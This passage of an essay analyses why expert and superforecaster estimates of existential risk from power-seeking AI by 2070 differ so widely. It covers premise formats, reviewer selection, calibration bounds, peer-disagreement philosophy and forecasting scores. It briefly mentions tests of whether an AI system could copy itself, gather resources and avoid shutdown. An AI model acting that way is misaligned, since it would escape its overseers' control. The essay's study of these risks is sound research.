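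If the reviewers had some of the public's trouble with small numbers, Thorstad's total would be the most affected. If he had written 1% and 5% for those premises, which might have expressed "very unlikely" to him just as well, his total would have been 0.0022%. That is a hundred times higher, though still about 180 times lower than Garfinkel's. Nothing in his answers shows that he chose the figures so loosely. But Open Philanthropy had asked for only a loose sense of his view, and a loose estimate of such a small probability can easily be off by a factor of ten.

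Dividing the question into six premises also let reviewers reach low totals without giving any single premise a very low probability. Garfinkel's lowest answer was 15% and Aschenbrenner's was 20%, yet both totals were 0.5% or less. Garfinkel's surprise at his own total suggests that the format can affect the estimate of even an expert who has thought about the subject for years. The effect is perhaps a factor of five, far less than the effect of wording on the public.

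Lifland argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the six-premise format biases estimates downward, but this bias may not increase the spread. If the format lowered every reviewer's total by the same factor, the ratios between the totals would stay the same. The spread would widen in ratio only if the format lowered the optimists' totals by a larger factor, as the comparison of Garfinkel with Soares suggests it might.

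The same estimate can sound more or less cautious depending on how it is worded. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a reader pointed out that giving disaster a 5% chance means being about 95% confident that it won't happen, which the reader thought was awfully confident. A person might find 5% alarmingly high when thinking about the risk of disaster, but also find 95% far too confident when thinking about the chance of safety. The questions on the reviewers' form were about disaster at every step, and the same people might have answered questions about safety somewhat differently.

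### Whom Open Philanthropy asked

Carlsmith says only that the reviews came from "various sources" and does not explain how Open Philanthropy picked the reviewers. Open Philanthropy told reviewers on the form that it would share their answers with Carlsmith so he could improve the next version. People who want to improve a draft look for readers who will find its weaknesses, and may invite some who think the whole argument is wrong. That's a sensible way to collect objections, but it could easily make experts look more divided than they are.

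Some of the reviewers had ties to the author or the funder. Garfinkel had read earlier drafts and discussed them with Carlsmith, who called Garfinkel's work on arguments about AI risk an important inspiration. Kokotajlo worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI. Thorstad and Tarsney were philosophers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which later published Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* as a working paper. Open Philanthropy, the funder, had given grants both to Thorstad's institute and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked. Soares gave the highest estimate and Thorstad the lowest, so a wish to please the funder is a poor explanation for their estimates.

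The two anonymous reviewers, who both had technical backgrounds, gave estimates below Carlsmith's. Two people are too few to show that people who build or study AI are less worried than people who write about its risks.

The public spread also depends on which reviewers agreed to publication. At the end of the form, Open Philanthropy asked each reviewer whether it could publish their answers and whether it could name them. If the academic economist who declined gave an extreme estimate, the public spread is too narrow. If the estimate was moderate, the published reviews make opinion look slightly more scattered than it was.

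Developments in AI between the early and late reviews could also explain some of the difference between their estimates. The ten original estimates have a median of 2%. The two that Carlsmith added later, Lifland's and Levinstein's, are both well above that. Including them raises the median to 2.75% but doesn't change either end of the range.

Even if Open Philanthropy had drawn the twelve reviewers at random from a list of experts, we could infer little about experts in general from their estimates. One reviewer in twelve gave an estimate as low as Thorstad's. In a random sample, that would be compatible with anything from about 0.2% to 38% of all experts holding such a view (95% confidence interval). The median would be nearly as uncertain. The range between the third-lowest and third-highest estimates, 0.4% to 30%, would contain the true median for all experts about 96% of the time. Since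 the sample wasn't random, even these intervals understate the uncertainty.

People on either side of the debate can complain about who is missing from the list of reviewers. Someone who thinks the risk is high could say that the list leans towards sceptics, since only four of the twelve reviewers gave estimates above 10%. In a 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, the median estimate was a 30% chance that AI systems pursuing unintended goals would make the future drastically less valuable. That is about eleven times the reviewers' median, although the survey set no 2070 deadline and covered some outcomes the report might not count.

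But a sceptic could answer that people who work on long-term AI risk chose to because they already thought the risk was high, and that several of the reviewers came from much the same circles. Someone who finds the subject silly is unlikely to read a long report about it and then answer more than a dozen questions. The XPT had a similar problem, as about 42% of its experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common.

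Both complaints are reasonable and compatible, because the list may contain too few people who work on AI safety and too few who have never taken the subject seriously. To measure how widely experts disagree, Open Philanthropy would have had to define a group in advance, invite people from it at random and record how many refused.

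## What disagreement by itself proves about the estimates

Even a properly drawn sample of experts would have shown only how far apart their estimates were. Concluding that the estimates are unreliable requires a further argument, and "unreliable" can mean several things.

A reviewer can be unsure of their own estimate, as Carlsmith was when his moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Reviewers can disagree with one another even if each feels quite sure. Their estimates can also be inaccurate, meaning far from what the evidence supports, or useless to someone who has to make a decision.

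People can agree and all be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts that scientists believed for more than thirty years that humans have 48 chromosomes, when the correct number is 46. Estimates that differ widely can still support the same decision. If one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 40% and another at 90%, at least one of them may be badly wrong, but both forecasts give you a good reason to take an umbrella.

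*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. It points out that risk managers often have to work with imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgements. If doing nothing is one of the options, they can't avoid choosing, so they have to use the rough numbers they have. This is a good reason not to discard an estimate merely because experts dispute it, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is accurate enough to help.

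### The smallest error that fits the spread

Suppose for now that the evidence supported exactly one probability, *t*, for all the reviewers. Let *x* be a reviewer's estimate and *m* the average of all the estimates. One can split each reviewer's error into two parts:

*x* − *t* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (*x* − *m*)² + (*m* − *t*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*). If we average this over all the reviewers, the last term disappears, because *m* − *t* is the same for everyone and the differences *x* − *m* add up to zero. That leaves:

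average of (*x* − *t*)² = (*m* − *t*)² + average of (*x* − *m*)²

The average squared error of a set of estimates equals the squared error of their average plus their variance. For example, if two people say 10% and 30% and the right answer is 5%, their errors are 5 and 25 points, and the average of the squares is 325. Their average, 20%, is off by 15 points, which gives a squared error of 225. The variance of their estimates is the other 100.

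If we treat "under 0.001%" as 0.001% and "above 77%" as 77%, the twelve estimates have an average of 16.8% and a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. So if one number was right for all twelve reviewers, their root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, was at least about 26 points. This is because the average squared error equals the variance (the square of the standard deviation) plus the square of the gap between the average estimate and the right number, which can't be negative.

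The same calculation works for odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation of the reviewers' odds is about a factor of 100. The table shows how large the typical error would be for several possible right answers.

| If the right answer was | Typical error in percentage points | Typical error in odds, in orders of magnitude |
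|---|---|---|
| 0.00002% | 31 | 5.2 |
| 2% | 30 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 28 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 29 | 2.5 |
| 77% | 65 | 3.1 |

These are large errors for a quantity that can only lie between 0% and 100%. If the reviewers were all trying to estimate one number, they can't have been accurate as a group, and to that extent their estimates are unreliable.

But the identity doesn't show which reviewers made the errors. The average error can be large even if one or more reviewers were exactly right. If the right estimate was 2%, Wallace and Anonymous 1 had no error. If it was 77%, Soares had none and nearly everyone else was far off.

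Which reviewers look most wrong also depends on the scale. If the right answer were 5%, Kokotajlo and Soares would account for 92% of the total squared error in percentage points, and Thorstad, who would be only five points off, would account for about a quarter of 1%. In log odds, Thorstad and Anonymous 2 would account for 82%, and Kokotajlo and Soares for 11%. If we leave out the two lowest estimates, the standard deviation in odds falls to about one order of magnitude, but in percentage points it rises slightly, to 27. If we leave out the two highest instead, the standard deviation in percentage points falls to 9.

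It is more useful to compare the estimates with the probability that the evidence supports than with the outcome, and different reviewers may have had different evidence. The catastrophe will either happen by 2070 or not, so judging by the outcome would make 0% and 100% the only right answers. The identity holds for those values too, and the typical error would be 31 points if the catastrophe doesn't happen and 87 if it does. But by that standard, someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads is always 50 points off, and we wouldn't call that estimate unreliable.

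### How far apart calibrated people can be

A person is calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that, for example, about 30% of the events they give a 30% probability happen. Two calibrated people can give very different probabilities for the same event, since one may know something the other doesn't. In that case neither has made a mistake, and the error identity doesn't apply, because there is no single *t*.

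But a calibrated person who starts from 5% can reach Soares's figure at most 6.5% of the time, however good their information is. Suppose there are 1,000 questions like this one, where the shared evidence supports a 5% chance. About 50 of the events will happen. If the person's extra information leads them to give 77% or more on some of the questions, at least 77% of those events must happen. Only 50 events happen altogether, so the person can do this on at most 65 questions (50 divided by 0.77).

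There is hardly any such limit on low estimates. The other 950 events don't happen, and a very well-informed person could give each of them a probability near zero. So calibrated people could often give estimates as low as Thorstad's, if they often had evidence that almost ruled out the event.

Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions*, studied how often two such people can end up far apart if they share a starting probability and then receive different information. Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory predictions*, proved that the exact limit on how often they can differ by at least 1 − *δ* is 2*δ*/(1 + *δ*), where *δ* is less than one half. For a gap of 77 points, *δ* is 0.23 and the limit is about 37%.

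The following example reaches the limit. Suppose an event happens 37% of the time, and whenever it does, exactly one of two experts, picked at random, receives conclusive proof. That expert says 100%. The other says 23%, which is the correct probability for someone who has received no proof. Both experts are perfectly calibrated, yet they are 77 points apart every time the event happens.

*Contradictory predictions with multiple agents* (Cichomski and Osękowski, 2022) shows that the limit on the probability of a given gap grows in proportion to the number of people until it reaches 100%. For a 77-point gap, it reaches 100% with six people, so there is no limit for twelve. If we don't know the starting probability, the width of the reviewers' range alone can't show that any of them was badly calibrated.

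A low starting probability makes the limits tighter. The table lists them, using Carlsmith's 5% as an example. The last three rows follow from upper limits on averages. For instance, a formula reported by Burdzy and Pitman implies that, with a 5% starting probability, the highest of twelve estimates can average at most about 40%. It can therefore reach 77% no more than 52% of the time.

| Event | Starting probability | At most this often |
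|---|---|---|
| One person says 77% or more | 5% | 6.5% |
| Two people differ by 77 points or more | any | 37% |
| Twelve people include two who differ by 77 points or more | any | no limit |
| Two people differ by 77 points or more | 5% | 12% |
| Twelve people include two who differ by 77 points or more | 5% | 52% |
| Twelve people's estimates average 16.8% or more | 5% | 30% |

Twelve calibrated people who started from 5% could have produced these estimates, though that would have been somewhat surprising. If they had started from 15% or 20%, the high average would not be surprising.

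The reviewers shared some evidence, since they had all read the same long report, which set out most of the main arguments. But they also brought knowledge of their own. Anonymous 1 worked on an AI research team, several others were philosophers, and Lifland and Levinstein, who were added later, may have seen another year or more of AI progress. These differences in knowledge could reasonably lead people to different views about when APS systems will arrive.

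But the evidence would have to be very strong to explain the ends of the range. Evidence that is ten times as likely if an event will happen as if it won't multiplies a person's odds of the event by ten. To go from 5% to 77%, Soares would have needed evidence about 64 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. To go from 5% to 0.00002%, Thorstad would have needed evidence about 263,000 times as likely if it isn't coming as if it is. Thorstad's stated reasons are doubts about arguments that the other reviewers had also read, and it's hard to see what private evidence could be that strong.

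Besides calibration, the mathematical results assume that the two experts would reach the same conclusion if one learned everything the other knows. Burdzy and Pal call this "sharing the same worldview". Carlsmith and Soares explained their reasons to each other at length, as did Carlsmith and Garfinkel, but both pairs remained far apart. This suggests that the reviewers mostly differed in how they weighed shared evidence, though it isn't conclusive, because nobody can put everything they know into a written exchange.

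### What equally informed people should do about a disagreement

Philosophers have argued about what to believe when someone with the same evidence disagrees with you. They usually discuss epistemic peers, people who are equally well placed to judge a question. Matheson says in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* that peers are therefore equally likely to be right.

One response to disagreement is to move towards the other person's view. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, and a friend gets $45. The two of you have done this many times, and you have been right equally often when you disagreed. Christensen thinks you should now consider the two answers about equally likely. He says much the same about two weather forecasters with equally good records who study the same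 data and arrive at 55% and 45%.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and disagreement*, defends this "equal weight" view by considering what happens if you favor your own verdict. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and you begin by thinking that you are equally good at it. If you were 70% confident in your own verdict whenever you disagreed, you would end up very confident that you had the better record, even though you never learned who won any of the races. Your only basis would be the disagreements themselves and your assumption that your friend was wrong in most of them.

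If Christensen and Elga are right, and the reviewers regard one another as peers, then the more extreme reviewers should all change their estimates after reading the others. Thorstad should raise his a lot, and Soares should lower his a lot. How far each should move is less clear because it depends on the rule for pooling probabilities. Averaging their two percentages gives 38.5%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of only about 0.08%.

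Most of the reviewers gave their answers before Carlsmith published the set, so the spread mainly reflects their opinions before they could adjust toward one another's estimates. This is useful to an outsider because compromising first would have brought the estimates closer together without anyone learning anything new about AI.

Another view is that people can sometimes hold firm when a peer disagrees. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view. He had earlier suggested that how far each person should move depends on whose original opinion better fitted the evidence. His later total evidence view is that a person's belief should fit all their evidence, including both the original arguments and the fact that a peer disagrees. So if one juror has read the evidence correctly and another has misread it, the first may have good reason to move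 less. Cohen, in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, takes this challenge seriously but still thinks something close to equal weight must be correct.

On Kelly's view, a reviewer who had weighed Carlsmith's arguments well could stay near their original estimate. This may be good advice for that reviewer, but it doesn't help a funder much. The funder would first have to know who had weighed the arguments well, and would then have little need for the other eleven reviews.

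On a more permissive view, both people can be right to believe what they do. Kelly describes someone who gives a claim a 70% probability and meets a person with the same evidence who is slightly less confident. Each thinks the other's number is reasonable too. Kelly doesn't see why either should change their mind. He argues that anyone who says they must has to hold that a body of evidence always supports exactly one level of confidence, so that even a tiny departure is irrational. He finds that view too strict.

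Christensen is unconvinced by permissive views. He imagines two doctors who have studied the same patient and narrowed the cause down to two theories. One doctor gives the first theory 65%, and the other gives it 35%. The treatment based on that theory is excruciatingly painful. It would be strange for the first doctor to tell the second, "Your 35% is just as well supported as my 65%, but 65% happens to be my opinion, so I'm recommending the painful treatment." Christensen refers to Roger White for a fuller criticism.

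The dispute between Kelly and Christensen may matter less here than it seems, because on either view some of the spread in the estimates might not be error. Christensen allows that when evidence is thin, the one rational response could be a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Evidence about AI in 2070 is thin, and Open Philanthropy asked for single numbers, so reviewers who agreed on a range might have picked different points inside it.

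Suppose the evidence permits any answer from 1% to 40%, which is a generous range. Six of the twelve reviewers fall inside it and so have no error. If we measure the others' errors from the nearest end of the range, the typical error for all twelve falls by half in percentage points, from at least 26 to about 13, but only modestly in odds, from two orders of magnitude to about 1.6. Kelly's example involved a slight difference in confidence, and nothing in it suggests that the same evidence could permit both 0.00002% and 77%.

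These arguments are clearest when people know they are peers. Christensen's friends have a long record of dividing bills, and his forecasters have scores for their past predictions. The reviewers had no comparable record for this kind of question. Even a known peer doesn't deserve equal weight on every claim. Elga notes that if a trusted weather forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, you should conclude that the forecaster had gone crazy. You could conclude this because we know a great deal about what falls from the sky. Nobody knows as much about advanced AI, so it would be hard to dismiss 77% or 0.00002% just because it sounds absurd. But there is a more specific objection to the very low figure.

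### Whether an argument can support one in five million

If someone gives you an argument that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, you should ask how likely the argument is to be wrong. Ord and colleagues put this in a formula. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The argument provides only P(*X* if *A*). Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. If the disaster did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be that the argument was wrong.

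A failure rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they have every reason to be careful. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist's figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for the chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Any realistic chance of a mistake in the argument behind that figure is enormously larger than the figure itself.

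The objection applies to Thorstad's estimate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his reasoning fails, and that if it fails, Carlsmith's 5% is right. The risk is then at least 1% of 5%, or 0.05%, which is 2,500 times Thorstad's figure. His figure would be at least half of the true total only if the chance that his reasoning fails were no more than about one in 250,000.

Thorstad could reply that 0.00002% is the product of six probabilities, not the output of one argument, and that he may have allowed for his own mistakes when he chose each of them. If so, adding another allowance would count the same doubt twice. This reply is reasonable, but if his figure already includes the chance that he is wrong and Carlsmith is right, he must put that chance below about one in 250,000. People are rarely justified in being that confident in a philosophical argument, especially one that other capable people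 have examined and found less convincing.

He could also deny that the risk would be 5% if his reasoning failed. Carlsmith might be wrong too, for different reasons. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, explains why it is hard to put a number on the remaining possibilities. In his starting model, humanity has four chances to avoid destruction by AI, each with a 50% chance of failing, so the risk is 6.25%. Adding a fifth, catch-all chance for everything nobody has thought of, again at 50%, halves the risk to about 3.1%. But if the catch-all contains four separate ways to survive, each at 50%, the risk drops to 0.39%. Since we can't know how many ways it contains, Grossi sees no sensible basis for any particular figure.

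The table shows how much the choice matters. It gives the overall risk for someone who accepts Thorstad's figure if his reasoning is sound.

| Chance that the reasoning fails | Risk is 5% if it fails | Risk is 0.4% if it fails | Risk is 0.01% if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.04% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.004% | 0.00012% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.0004% | 0.00003% |

Every figure in the table is higher than 0.00002%, though some are still very low. The objection is therefore a good reason to think Thorstad's estimate is too low, but it doesn't show that the risk is anywhere near 5%.

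A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues describe a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, which put the risk of disaster below two in a billion per year. Tegmark and Bostrom later noticed a gap. The analysis relied on the Earth having survived so far, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year.

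The objection may prove too much, because one could say of anything, even dropping a pencil, that the argument for its safety might be wrong. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also accept that some tiny probabilities are sound, because otherwise no one could run a lottery, though a lottery organiser can work out the odds by counting the tickets. Thorstad might say that power-seeking AI is closer to the pencil, since he thinks nobody has made a good case for the danger. But Carlsmith's report describes a mechanism, and most of the other reviewers thought it had at least a 2% chance of leading to catastrophe.

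The same formula lowers the high estimates much less. If Soares's reasoning has a 1% chance of failing and the risk is then 5%, his 77% becomes 76.3%. With a 10% chance of failing, it becomes 69.8%, and it falls to 40% only if his reasoning is more likely than not to fail. Kokotajlo's 65% would fall only to 59% with a 10% chance of failure. Ord and colleagues note that the effect is symmetrical, so someone who gave humanity a one-in-five-million chance of *survival* would have the same problem as Thorstad. Soares left at most a 23% chance that things would turn out otherwise, already far more than most allowances for error. The chance that his reasoning fails is therefore a weak objection to his estimate, though there may be other good reasons to think it is too high.

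If we allow a 1% chance that each of the twelve reviewers' estimates rests on a mistake, and use 5% as the estimate in that case, the highest estimate is about 1,500 times the lowest, instead of 3.9 million times. With a 10% chance of a mistake, it is about 140 times the lowest. So most of the spread, measured as a ratio, disappears once we allow even a small chance that the lowest estimates rest on a mistake. In percentage points, a 10% chance of a mistake reduces the standard deviation only from 26 to 23, because Soares's and Kokotajlo's estimates are still far above the others.

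## Whether anything can show which reviewers were closer to right

The spread would matter much less if a funder could tell the good estimates from the bad ones. Waiting until 2070 would settle the question, but by then it would be too late to prevent anything, so any useful check has to be indirect. A funder can ask the same questions of people with a good forecasting record, see whose shorter-range predictions came true, or check which of the six premises now look more or less likely than they did in 2021.

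Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to this subject. Forecasters learn only slowly how accurate they were, and it is hard to find earlier events that can stand in for the outcome.

### Superforecasters' answers to the same questions

The most direct check came when Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had superforecasters review Carlsmith's report under a $231,000 contract that Open Philanthropy recommended. In September 2022, twenty-one of them, including ten AI experts, individually worked through almost the same survey as the reviewers. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where other superforecasters joined and forecasters could challenge one another. Everyone could update their forecasts a final time in May 2023.

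| Question | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median of the 21, September 2022 | Lowest and highest of the 21 | Median of the larger group, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 5% to 91.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 20% to 100% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 5% to 100% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 0.001% to 100% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | about 0% to 70% | 5% |
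| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 0.1% to 100% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | about 0% to 15% | 1% |

A few answers were not single numbers, and the table leaves them out. One forecaster gave the overall risk as "20% or around 0%".

If we judge the reviewers by the superforecasters' final estimate of 1%, Aschenbrenner, Wallace and Anonymous 1 were closest, each within a factor of two, and Garfinkel was close behind. But Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel and Wallace were low partly because they doubted that APS systems would arrive by 2070, and the superforecasters gave that premise 80%. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the last three. They reached a total like Aschenbrenner's for different reasons, so their agreement with him is weaker support than it first appears.

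The superforecasters also disagreed as much as the people they were supposed to check. Two gave totals even lower than Thorstad's, and a third gave one that rounds to zero. Even excluding that third answer, the highest estimate is about 7.5 million times the lowest. Knowing about AI didn't make them agree, because the AI experts among them gave both the lowest and the highest single figures. The experts' median was about 0.15%, and the non-experts' was about 0.35%.

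The superforecasters also had trouble with the six-step format. One stated an overall risk of 5%, but that person's six answers multiply to about 0.007%. The group's median answers from May 2023 multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% overall risk it stated. The group also gave a 6% chance that loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI) will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070. It gave AGI only a 40% chance of existing by 2070, half its figure for APS systems. The two terms have different definitions, but Carlsmith left open whether the difference could justify so large a gap.

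Carlsmith said in October 2023 that he had moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust their raw numbers on questions so far ahead. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people are less worried than he is. He thought the catastrophe premise was largely a question of ethics, where forecasting skill matters less. But that premise does not explain most of the gap, because the superforecasters' May medians would still multiply to only 0.5% with Carlsmith's 95% in place of their 40%.

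He accepted that the superforecasters' low estimates had to make him at least a little less worried, since high ones would have made him more worried. Suppose he had started at 5%, had thought there was an 80% chance that their estimates would be lower than his, and would have gone up to 8% if they were not. His two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 5%. Because he mostly expected the low result, it should only take him down to 4.25%.

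### Few changes of mind in the tournament

The XPT, held in 2022, was a larger exercise, with 169 forecasters. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports these figures and calls the XPT the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind.

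Extinction is a narrower event than Carlsmith's existential catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers counted any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive as extinction. A world in which AI systems rule over a billion powerless humans would be an existential catastrophe by Carlsmith's definition but not extinction by theirs. But the XPT's deadline was thirty years later. The medians therefore don't directly show whether 5% was too high.

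The superforecasters' individual estimates varied even more than the reviewers'. Some put the risk at exactly zero, and among the rest, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Thorstad's 0.00002% would not have been among the lowest tenth of their estimates, so it is less unusual than it looks beside the other eleven reviews. It may still be far too low, because the argument that anyone giving a very small probability has to allow for their own mistakes also applies to the superforecasters who gave very low estimates.

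Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, found minimal convergence during the tournament, even though the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations. This is less informative if participants hardly argued with each other, as some say was the case. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another had wanted calls and live chat instead of comment threads. A third commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

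The organisers also scored how well each participant predicted the others' forecasts, which they could do straight away. The participants who were best at this gave lower estimates of every risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That counts a little in favour of the sceptical reviewers. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, rewarding people for predicting one another produced forecasts as good as ordinary scoring did. The method assumes that careful thought brings people closer to the truth, so that the truth is the best guess at what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this holds for AI risk, because there is so little evidence to reason from. They add that future forecasters can now simply copy the published medians.

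### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worriers

The institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 to find out whether too little engagement was the problem. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists suggested by Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, wrote, held video calls and summarised one another's arguments well.

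The sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's drop was partly due to outside events, since three of the six participants in that group who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. A lack of effort or understanding therefore seems unlikely to explain why people disagree about AI risk.

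The researchers also asked the participants to look for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would on average narrow their disagreement by a little over 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

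The researchers give an example of a question that would count as fairly informative. A concerned person starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be reassuring. A reassuring answer would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and any other answer would raise it to 29.7%. This person would be quite responsive to evidence, but would most likely end up slightly more worried than before.

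The two groups agreed much more about the long run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including great losses of population or well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

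So the sceptics mostly expected a slower process, and because the question stopped at 2100, this disagreement about speed produced a 200-fold difference between the two groups' risk estimates. Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 may explain at least part of his reviewers' disagreement in the same way. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the difference between the sceptics and the concerned participants to broader outlooks. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. No event before 2030 is likely to settle which starting point is better.

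### Whose short-range forecasts came true

Some of the XPT's questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress on four measures, and the superforecasters were further off.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
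|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four results a probability about 2 to 4 times as high as the superforecasters did. The results are far from independent, because all four depend on how quickly language models improved, and anyone who misjudged that would have missed on every one. It therefore seems fairer to say that the experts did better by something like the ratio for a single result. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better, but only if the results were independent.

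The experts lost that advantage on other questions. For example, they were even more over-optimistic than the superforecasters about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across the 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

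The most important result for choosing between reviewers comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks. A funder who gave more weight to the people with the best short-range records would therefore have ended up with roughly the same spread of opinion about AI.

People can forecast AI progress to some extent. Open Philanthropy cites an analysis by Metaculus, a forecasting website, of its 152 resolved AI questions. The site's forecasts were clearly better than chance, though worse than its average on all subjects. But nobody has shown that this skill carries over to forecasting whether AI systems will take power.

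### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerated risk

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record could not settle the matter even if forecasters constantly made predictions about rare events. Imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, except that G never goes below 1% and so overstates any smaller risk. F and G forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. How many forecasts would each need to make for F to be 95% likely to have the better score?

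Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Let *ε* be G's minimum, here 0.01. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. F and G behave differently only on events with a true probability below *ε*, which are a fraction *ε* of the total.
2. On those events, F's expected score is better by an amount of order *ε*. Averaged over all events, the advantage is of order *ε*², or about one part in 10,000.
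3. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1. The average of *N* scores therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*).
4. For luck to be small beside an advantage of *ε*², *N* has to be of order 1/*ε*⁴, which is a hundred million.

With the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the advantage is only of order *ε*³, so the number of forecasts needed to detect it rises to about 1/*ε*⁶, or a trillion.

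These numbers are so large partly because F and G judge different events, and most of the variation in their scores comes from one of them getting easier questions or better luck. If both judged the same events, their scores would differ only on the few where their forecasts differ. Under the same assumptions, about 110,000 shared questions would then be enough, and the forecasters would differ on only about 1,100 of them. That is still a lot of questions, but about a thousand times fewer than a hundred million.

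Most of the reviewers are also much further apart than F and G. Suppose we trusted two of them equally at first, and could watch a series of separate events, to each of which they gave the same probabilities as they gave catastrophe. Each time an event didn't happen, the odds would shift towards the reviewer who thought it less likely. The table shows how many events in a row would have to not happen for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in favour of the lower estimate.

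| Higher estimate | Lower estimate | Events that would have to fail to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Soares, 77% | Thorstad, 0.00002% | 3 |
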